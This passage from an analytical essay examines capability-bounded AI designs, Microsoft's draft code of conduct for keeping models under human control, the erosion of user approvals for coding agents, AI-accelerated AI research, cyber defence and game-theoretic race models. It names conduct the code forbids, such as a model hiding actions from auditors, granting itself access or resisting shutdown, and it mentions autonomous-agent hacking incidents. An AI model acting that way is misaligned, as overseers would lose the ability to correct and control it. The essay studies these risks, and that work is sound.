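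### Where the law requires reasons or certificates

In some industries buyers have less choice, because regulators already require explanations or evidence of safety.

American law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons if the applicant asks, and a low score isn't a sufficient reason. A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can simply list the factors that lost the applicant the most points, so the rule favours scorecards and other simple statistical models. But lenders were already using scorecards before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and if Cynthia Rudin is right about data in tables, they give up little accuracy by keeping them. The law also doesn't ban complex models. Some lenders use one and then run a second calculation to estimate which inputs mattered most, which gives the applicant reasons but doesn't make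 the model itself easier to understand.

Aviation rules have had a stronger effect. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. These checks suit ordinary programs but not neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights. A few tests can run every line of a network's code and reveal almost nothing about what it will do. Manufacturers have therefore relied on conventional software for critical functions.

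ACAS X, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, shows one way around the problem. Its designers used an optimisation program to calculate in advance how good each possible instruction would be in a vast number of encounters, and stored the results in tables. In flight, the system looks up the aircraft's situation and issues an instruction to climb or descend. People didn't write the entries by hand, but the tables don't change in flight, and engineers can test them before installation.

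The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated use, based on evidence that it is safe and effective for that use. It has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, mostly for radiology, and many contain neural networks whose reasoning no doctor could follow. The FDA's approach favours narrow systems that stay fixed after approval, although manufacturers can now get certain updates approved in advance.

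So regulation can change which technology companies use, but these examples offer only partial support for cognitive emulation. Lenders must give reasons for a decision, aircraft makers must show that software meets its specification, and device makers must show that a product works for one purpose. None of these rules rewards a general system for staying near human ability. A CoEm is meant to be general-purpose, but under rules like the FDA's, each new medical use might need its own approval. The examples also don't show what buyers would choose freely, since an airline isn't allowed to fly an uncertified aircraft to save money.

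### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has made limits a more prominent part of its public position than most large AI developers have. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), by the company's AI chief, proposed systems with restricted autonomy that concentrate on particular problems, usually within one domain, rather than "an unbounded and unlimited entity". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

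Suleyman's proposal allows AI to exceed human ability. His main example, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis called MAI-DxO, scored 85% on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors scored about 20% at best. Suleyman argued that a series of such specialised systems would be easier to align and contain than one general superintelligence. His proposal is close to Mateusz's Bounded AI, which may far exceed people within its domain.

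But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models through a series of steps, and it got its best results with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Microsoft's leading example of a domain-specific superintelligence therefore relied on bounded deployment rather than a capability-bounded model.

The essay also gave outsiders no way to check the limits. It set no maximum capability, offered no test for excessive autonomy, and did not say when Microsoft would stop development. Suleyman acknowledged that developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster, and said that solving this would take coordination among companies and governments.

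The promise to limit AI looks weaker still because Microsoft made it while entering a race it had previously left largely to OpenAI. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could do, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025), but the companies had since renegotiated it. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the new team as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI.

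### What the draft Code would require

Microsoft became more specific in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) gives the fullest account of its rules. The Code ranks above the policies of the business operating a model, which rank above the user's instructions. Businesses and users can customise a model, but they can't override the requirements for human control or the absolute constraints, which cover, among other things, help with weapons and offensive hacking.

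Under those requirements, a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It must not set its own goals, give itself more access, hide its actions from human auditors or continue after its authorisation expires. When it uses tools, it should have only the access its task needs. According to The Indian Express's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, a model that breaks the rules has failed, even if it completes the task.

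InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that, under the Code, Microsoft would also not allow communication beyond ordinary human understanding, either in a model's chain of thought or between agents. This restriction seems to rule out reasoning in hidden states, and it might make Microsoft's models perform somewhat worse.

These commitments are useful, but they restrict what a model does without limiting its abilities. A model that could break into a bank's network would comply with them as long as it didn't break in. Even if training on the Code worked perfectly, the model would still be unbounded.

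Microsoft had not trained any current model on the Code and did not claim that it already worked. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use the new version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the Code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives cannot guarantee alignment. Microsoft also said it would give up some capability, generality or autonomy to preserve human control, but it did not say how much, so the promise is hard to break. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* notes that the Code applies only to the company's in-house models, known as MAI.

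Microsoft is also preparing tests of 15 basic behaviours. In one scenario described by InfoCom, a model has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the finished parts. The published examples are artificial conversations, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a long job with real tools. Microsoft also says that some authorised organisations in fields such as national security and defensive cybersecurity may need capabilities that ordinary settings do not provide, Help Net Security reports. That may be reasonable, but the limits could then be weakest for the most powerful customers.

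### What Microsoft sells

The models Microsoft released in November 2026 are specialised, but mainly to keep them cheap. In an interview covered by The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026), Suleyman said that building for separate domains kept costs low while Microsoft matched its rivals. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* lists the company's own comparisons:

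| Microsoft model | Compared with | Performance | Price relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of rival's | 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% of rival's | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better on one security benchmark | Under 2% per task |

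Microsoft chose the benchmarks, and promotional discounts may account for part of the price difference. Still, if the figures are roughly right, a restricted domain can be a commercial advantage. A developer who leaves out advanced mathematics can charge less to customers who only want routine code.

Unfortunately, two of the domains where limited systems sell, coding and cybersecurity, are high-risk in Mateusz's sense, since a model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Microsoft dealt with this by offering its security model to a small group of customers at first, which restricted access without reducing the model's capabilities.

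Customers can also license the weights of Microsoft's models and train them further for their own businesses. Microsoft may forbid misuse by contract, but a customer who holds the weights can change a model much more deeply than one who only writes instructions for it, and further training can weaken the behaviour Microsoft trained in. This could become a serious gap in the Code once Microsoft starts training models on it.

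Specialisation may also be temporary. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose frontier model. Ali Farhadi, who leads the Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that building the company's own frontier models is part of a long-term mission of self-sufficiency. So Microsoft's models are not in fact capability-bounded, and its plans do not suggest that they will be.

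Its advertising suggests that it doesn't expect limits to attract many buyers either. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also promotes the company's reasoning model, with "top SWE-Bench Pro results at a mid-weight price". (SWE-Bench Pro is a test of programming ability.)

### What happens when users gain experience

Buyers who start with tight limits may loosen them once the system has worked well for a while. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the best data on this, mostly from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent act without approval.

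People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked on each run before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change came from a small number of ambitious uses.

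The long runs grew steadily longer instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concluded that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were probably also gaining trust, attempting harder projects and benefiting from product improvements. It thinks existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, some limits will loosen even without better models.

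Experienced users kept supervising, however. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be better supervision, since a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day soon stops reading. But it works only if the user notices a problem before the agent does something irreversible.

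People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Most use was still fairly cautious. Across all tasks, about 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible.

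The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the results the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. This weakens the comparison, because such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Some may also have switched off approvals only because they found out how. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users arrived. Claude itself classified the actions on the public interface, often without seeing the whole system around them.

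Even so, there is a simple economic reason to expect users to drop approvals. Let q be the chance that an action contains a mistake the user would catch, d the damage the mistake would do to the user, and c the cost of checking. A user who considers only their own losses will keep checking as long as

qd > c.

As a system becomes more reliable, its owner has less reason to keep limits that mainly protect other people. Suppose an engineer who costs £60 an hour takes 10 seconds to check an action, so each check costs about 17p, and a mistake costs the engineer's company £20. If one action in 100 contains a mistake, a check saves the company 20p on average and is just worth making. If the model improves until only one action in 1,000 contains one, a check saves 2p and the company should stop checking. Suppose also that one action in a million would do £1 million of damage to other people. Each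 check would save them £1 on average, far more than it costs, but the company's calculation leaves that saving out.

### A ceiling that its owner can raise

Any user can switch off an approval button, and a limit inside the system may be removable too. In a spring 2023 interview with the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Connor Leahy said he expected it to be straightforward to make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent by "changing variables". Its safety case would then fail and, he said, "you die". He wanted a system that would be safe for a responsible user who followed the exact protocol.

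He presumably meant settings such as how much computing power the system has or how quickly its parts communicate. If so, the owner of a cognitive emulation system would choose its human-level ceiling and could later remove it. Developers might still be able to justify an upper limit for a particular version with particular settings, which nobody can do for a frontier model. But that justification would no longer hold once somebody changed the settings, and the owner would have more reason to change them as rivals improved.

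Leahy may have been wrong about how easy this would be. More computing power might only make human-style reasoning faster, without producing ideas that people couldn't have had. Other kinds of limit should also be harder to remove. If a developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data, an owner who wants it back has to find the material and train the model on it, though this is probably not a large obstacle for a rich company.

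Copying is harder to prevent than misuse by the owner. One critic of the proposal argued that a working CoEm would encourage many others to reproduce it, even if Conjecture leaked nothing, because they would know that such a design could work. They might not keep its safety properties. A copier could keep the readable components, which make the software easier to repair, but remove the capability limit. In a free market, customers who wanted more than human-level ability would then choose the copy over the original. A superhuman system that people could partly read might still be safer than an opaque one, but Conjecture's safety argument would no longer apply to it.

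Leahy's answer was to keep the system secure and use it to create enormous economic value, which Conjecture would trade with everybody in return for their not building AGI. He also expected to work closely with national governments to protect the system. The plan works only if the CoEm is valuable enough to buy off every serious rival while staying at the human level, and the payments would have to grow as rivals' alternatives became more profitable. It also requires secrecy, which makes the limit hard for outsiders to check. The same critic pointed out that a locked-down CoEm would look much like any other black box from outside, so customers would have to trust that it was safe.

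## Could bounded systems do enough to protect against unbounded ones?

A bounded system could lose in the market and still matter if it helped end the period in which someone might build AI that nobody can control. Connor Leahy of Conjecture described two ways a human-level system might do this. People could use it to speed up alignment research and learn how to make much stronger AI safe before anyone builds it. Or its owner could use it to create great wealth and pay everyone else not to build general AI. Both plans need the bounded system to arrive well before an uncontrollable one, and judging by the evidence from late 2026, there is less time for that than most forecasters had expected.

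### Using human-level systems to solve alignment

Leahy explained the research plan in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He claimed only that a CoEm would be bounded, not that it would be aligned. He defined an aligned system as one that reliably does what its user wants even when the user makes a mistake, so it would refuse an order that would accidentally hurt the user. A CoEm would carry out that order, and the harm could be severe. It would give its user something like a thousand extra researchers rather than one mind a thousand times cleverer. Leahy said a CoEm couldn't invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented.

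A CoEm's main advantage as a researcher would be that people could check its work. It would supply a record of the evidence and reasoning behind each result, and the user could ask for more detail. A language model can also explain its answers, but it may explain the same answer differently when asked again, and neither explanation has to be the real cause. This matters a great deal in alignment research, because an untrustworthy model could write a convincing safety proposal that doesn't work.

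The plan has at least five premises:

- Human-level reasoning is enough to solve the problem. Leahy thought people overrate lone genius, and that most science happens on paper, between people and in institutions.
- Users follow the rules. Leahy imagined a 200-page safety manual of things not to do.
- Nobody steals the system or publishes it. Leahy wanted security of the kind that protects state secrets.
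- The research finishes before somebody else builds an uncontrollable system.
- Whoever builds the strongest AI then uses the results, even if they carry an alignment tax.

Human-level reasoning may well be enough, but nobody knows. Leahy said he had no idea where to start on building an aligned system, and a thousand extra researchers would help much more if people knew how to divide up the problem. The security premise looks weaker. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that if the leading companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Conjecture would have needed better security than those companies with a tiny fraction of their money.

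### Paying rivals not to build general AI

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Leahy described a plan to offer people whatever they wanted in return for a promise not to build AGI.

The plan assumes, to begin with, that the CoEm's owner can afford the price. A developer who cares only about money will accept a payment P if

P > sV,

where s is its chance of building AGI and V is what it expects AGI to be worth to it. A company that sees a 10% chance of winning £10 trillion will want more than £1 trillion, and ten such companies will want more than £10 trillion between them. The price falls if a company fears that AGI would kill its owners too. But the companies still building AGI are mostly the ones that have already decided to accept that risk.

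A CoEm's owner also has to offer something that people can't buy elsewhere. In 2023, a system that could do ordinary office work would have been nearly unique. Unbounded models now do a growing share of that work, so the owner would have to offer something the CoEm did better, more cheaply or more safely.

Every developer would then have to keep its promise. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of doing so, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. The temptation to cheat also grows as others drop out of the race, because the last developer left would have AGI to itself. Paying in instalments would help, since a developer that cheated would lose the remaining payments, but a company about to control the most powerful technology in history might not care about the money. A standing offer to pay anyone who could build AGI not to build it would also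 encourage new companies to appear capable of it.

Somebody would also have to inspect data centres to catch cheating, which a private company has no authority to do. Leahy expected Conjecture to work closely with governments, so the plan may not have been as naive as it sounds. A milder version, in which governments share the benefits of bounded AI with countries that agree not to build the unbounded kind, seems sensible. Countries with no realistic chance of leading the race would give up little by accepting. But this would only make a ban more attractive, and somebody would still have to enforce it.

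### The gap between useful and dangerous

The research plan is in trouble if, as one early critic thought, AI able to help much with alignment would be only slightly weaker than dangerous AI. In terms of dates, the plan succeeds only if

t_B + W < t_D,

where t_B is the date on which the bounded system becomes useful, W is how long the alignment research takes with its help, and t_D is the date on which somebody builds a dangerous system. A wide gap in ability is no comfort if the leading developer crosses it in a few months.

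Some of what Leahy said supports the critic. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he guessed that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. A thousand CoEms working together would have roughly that much ability. Leahy answered that a CoEm would not be an agent, because a person would supply its goals and drive. But he also said that anyone who told the system to build nanotechnology and ran it in a loop, so that it kept choosing its own next step, would die. The same software would then be useful or dangerous depending on how someone ran it. He added that breaking the safety guarantees would often make such a system stronger, which gives its users an ongoing reason to break them.

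Experience in 2026 shows that the gap isn't zero. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, and no catastrophe followed. But being useful to researchers is a much lower standard than solving alignment. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, and the human workweeks it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Some harms also arrived before any agent could run an alignment project by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several prominent hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous agents. These incidents were nowhere near a takeover, but they make it harder to believe that AI will become fully useful before it becomes at all dangerous.

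### Should bounded AI do alignment research at all?

Supporters of bounded AI disagree about how much alignment research it should do. Conjecture wanted its system to do this research, while Mateusz would let a Bounded AI do only the parts that people can reliably check.

How Mateusz describes a system helps explain his caution. He asks how far its effects are limited and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. The laboratory can contain much of the harm from a drug-discovery assistant, since a bad compound can stay there, but the results of alignment research are supposed to be used outside it. A mistaken theory does no harm on paper, but it could do unlimited harm once a developer relied on it to build a superintelligence, and by then people might be unable to interrupt the harm.

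Conjecture could reply that the same is true of theories written by people, and that if a CoEm reasons as people do and shows its reasoning, letting it work on alignment is no more dangerous than hiring more researchers. That is a good reply if people can check the reasoning as fast as it is produced, which is doubtful with a thousand fast CoEms. Alignment also has no equivalent of a clinical trial, in which a wrong theory about superintelligence could fail safely.

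The parts that people can check might include repeating an experiment, writing code that has to pass good tests, or searching for a counterexample to a conjecture. People couldn't check a judgment about whether a training method will still work on a far stronger system. Mateusz's compromise seems right, but it limits the speed-up. If people can check 60% of the work, and AI does that part instantly, the whole project goes only 2.5 times as fast, because people must do the other 40% at their usual speed.

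### Why automated AI research matters most

Most abilities give their owner an advantage in one market, but an AI's skill at AI research also helps its owner build a better AI researcher, which can then help build the next one. A developer who uses such systems freely can therefore pull ahead of one who follows stricter rules, and the gap can grow faster each year.

By late 2026 there was evidence that this had started. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

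Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the rate of progress is more impressive than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four, and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

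Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so their guess supports her estimate only weakly.

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

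To see how this could affect a developer who stays within limits, suppose one developer uses no AI in its research and makes one year of progress each year. A second uses a bounded system that always makes research 1.7 times as fast. A third also starts at 1.7 times, but its AI keeps improving, so the extra 0.7 doubles every six months. The table gives each developer's total progress, measured in years of research without AI.

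| | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in research | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Bounded AI, fixed help | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Unbounded AI, growing help | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

For six months the bounded developer hardly notices the difference. After two years it is more than six years behind, although it never slowed down. The disadvantage from lagging, which had looked fixed, grows over time, much like the disadvantage from a capability ceiling.

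The example also shows how quickly the research plan would have to work. If uncontrollable AI is five years away at the old pace, the third developer gets there in 18 months. If alignment needs ten more years of work at human speed, bounded systems must make that work nearly seven times as fast, starting immediately. Under Mateusz's restriction, even AI that worked instantly could reach that speed only if people could reliably check at least 85% of the work. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each faster generation also leaves less time to make sure a new model is safe before it helps build its successor.

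The six-month doubling is invented. Its form comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which estimated the doubling time of the speedup AI gives programmers and extrapolated from that. Progress could easily be slower, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need chips. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck, at least for the next year.

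The evidence for the acceleration itself is also weaker than the headlines suggest. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was missing too much, and notes that critics doubt METR's independence because METR relies on Anthropic for access. Even people who share the AI Futures Project's worries disagree about the dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman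 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

That chance is still very high for a plan that needs several quiet years. Nobody had a working CoEm in December 2026, and the company that proposed it no longer existed. Unless somebody slows the leading developers down, both of Leahy's routes will probably start too late.

### Cyber defence as a practical case

Bounded systems might also protect people in a more modest way, by making the world harder to attack. Computer security is a good place to look for evidence, because attackers already use AI and defenders can often test whether a repair works.

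DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted some of the flaws. The systems combined language models with conventional program analysis, such as fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. A language model might suggest which inputs to try, and later write a patch. Ordinary software then confirmed that the input crashed the program and that the patch stopped the crash without breaking anything else. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

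This is encouraging, because the language models of 2025 were much weaker than today's and the conventional tools made up for some of their unreliability. But it is evidence only for bounded deployment, because the models themselves were mostly general-purpose products from the large AI companies.

Defenders may not need much AI against the attackers they face now. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no abilities from their tools that a typical attacker lacked. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency thought good security practice would prevent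 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* recommends mostly basic steps, such as finding out which systems are exposed to the internet, closing off as many as possible, and limiting how many requests one account can make. Defenders can also plant fake credentials that no honest user would touch, which reveal an automated intruder and waste its time. None of these measures requires a superhuman defender. The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence eventually, but wants organisations to get the basics right first.

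The NCSC's judgement covers the attacks it saw, in which attackers mostly used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency also expects worse attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency's annual review warns that Britain's infrastructure will probably suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, most likely from hostile states. The agency followed this in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

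A stronger attacker could find flaws that nobody else knew about. No patch would exist for them, so keeping software up to date would no longer be enough. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and a bounded defender has a 90% chance of finding each. On average it would miss two, and it would have only a 12% chance of finding them all, while a more capable attacker needs just one that it missed. The stronger side would then usually win, as in chess, and the defender's disadvantage from its capability ceiling would grow with each new model its opponents obtained.

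Defenders have advantages that chess players lack. They can examine the source code before release, and one patch can protect every user. They can also isolate computers so that an intruder who gets into one can't reach the rest. Best of all, they can sometimes prove that a program has no flaw of a certain type. A correct proof holds however clever the attacker is, so a bounded system could provide a good deal of protection by writing proofs for an ordinary program to check. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

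Speed may be a bigger problem than intelligence. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses almost nothing when an agent makes a mistake, while a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong machine may harm its patients. So defenders will often want a person to approve each change, and attackers can act during the delay. Many energy companies also run old equipment that wasn't designed to be connected to the internet, and some old industrial systems are hard to patch. Even a system that found every flaw in such equipment would mostly find flaws the owner can't fix, so the owner would have to disconnect the machine or buy a new one.

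## What happens to a costly safe design in a race?

A developer who adopts a bounded design gives something up and may therefore lose to a rival who doesn't. Researchers have built many formal models of this problem, and nearly all treat safety as something a team can increase or decrease gradually. That assumption suits an ordinary alignment tax but not a capability ceiling, because a system with a fixed ceiling can't win a race to build something above it, however much skill or money its developer has.

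### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI, which lies between 0 and μ.
- μ is the highest possible capability. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.
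- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Δ is the leader's capability minus that of the next-best team.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

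Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader wants s to be high, because s is its own chance of success, but if it takes too many precautions the follower will overtake it. The follower is less capable by Δ, so to match the leader's score it must take Δ less safety. It would then win with safety s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that at 1 − e, so its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as

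s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the follower gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or holds back. At a safety level of 0.5, the follower would get 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from holding back, so it would skimp on safety and win. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's limit to 0.8.

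### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The values in the table come from their formulas with μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
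| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the best two are usually closer together. The average lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. But if skill matters much more (μ = 4) and teams know only their own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

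More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team in that position can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would change who wins, but it knows that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. Once teams learn that the race is close, they have a much stronger reason to cut corners. This result depends on teams choosing their safety level only once, and models in which they can watch and respond to each other give different results.

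### A ceiling amounts to leaving the race

This model works well for a design that only slows its developer, because the delay uses up part of the developer's lead. It doesn't fit a design with a fixed capability ceiling, because a team that builds one has in effect withdrawn from the race. However skilled the team is, its system never becomes the AI that ends the race.

Withdrawing from the race can be sensible for the leader. In the two-team example, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.4. If it builds a bounded system instead, the follower has no competitor and, in this model, no reason to skimp on safety. The follower then wins with complete safety, an outcome the leader values at 0.5.

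That conclusion changes if there is a third team. Suppose the three capabilities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75. If the leader withdraws, the next team is ahead by only 0.05 and has room for a safety level of only 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%, and the former leader's payoff falls to 0.05. A careful leader that adopts a bounded design alone can therefore make everyone less safe, including itself. The example is extreme, and a real developer with no rivals might still skimp on safety to save money. But it gives a safety-minded company a decent reason to be wary of bounding its systems while several close competitors don't bound theirs.

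### When help for safety backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of it. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

In this model, making a technology safer reduces the danger of each version, but it can also tempt a state into using a version it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a cautious version has a 2% chance of disaster and a powerful one 20%, and a state uses the cautious one. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 10%, the state may switch, raising the actual risk from 2% to 10%. If they cut it to 1%, switching lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements are less likely to backfire in this way between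 bitter enemies, presumably because they are already using the dangerous version.

This counts against using cognitive emulation research to make unbounded models easier to monitor. If the methods helped only somewhat, companies might respond by giving those models more power. The same could happen with any partial safety technique, so it isn't a reason to stop the research, but some improvements may not reduce risk.

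*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that a developer that is behind and would hate to lose may gamble on an unsafe system, because that is its only chance of winning, unless it is so far behind that it gives up. A developer with a fixed capability ceiling falls further behind every year, so if it can remove the ceiling, it has most reason to do so early, while it could still catch up.

Governments might try to help by changing the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled teams that buy computing and divide it between performance p and safety s:

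p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for each, A and B measure how productive that computing is, and α and β set how quickly its returns diminish. The safety tax is θ, and if it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. If a team doubles all its computing, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, a θ of 0.5 makes the team 19% safer by this measure, while a θ of 2 makes it 29% less safe. More expensive computing therefore improves safety among identical teams only if θ exceeds α/β. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, so it is hard to say whether restricting computing power would improve safety in this way.

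Jensen and colleagues found that a huge subsidy to one team can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the team gets far enough ahead to be careful without losing the race. But subsidising a team that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety. A government also can't use subsidies to give a bounded developer a lead above its capability ceiling.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a team's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all teams. If we use time horizon as the measure of performance, a system capped at 8 hours has a 23% chance against one rival at 27 hours. After a year at the growth rate METR measured, the rival reaches 272 hours and the capped system's chance falls to 3%. After two years it is 0.3%. A system that always has half its rival's horizon keeps a one-in-three chance.

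### When a safety rule helps

Requiring every team to take precautions can also do harm if the precautions cost more than they are worth. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models a race in which safe teams pay an extra cost and advance at normal speed, while unsafe teams avoid that cost and advance faster but risk disaster to themselves.

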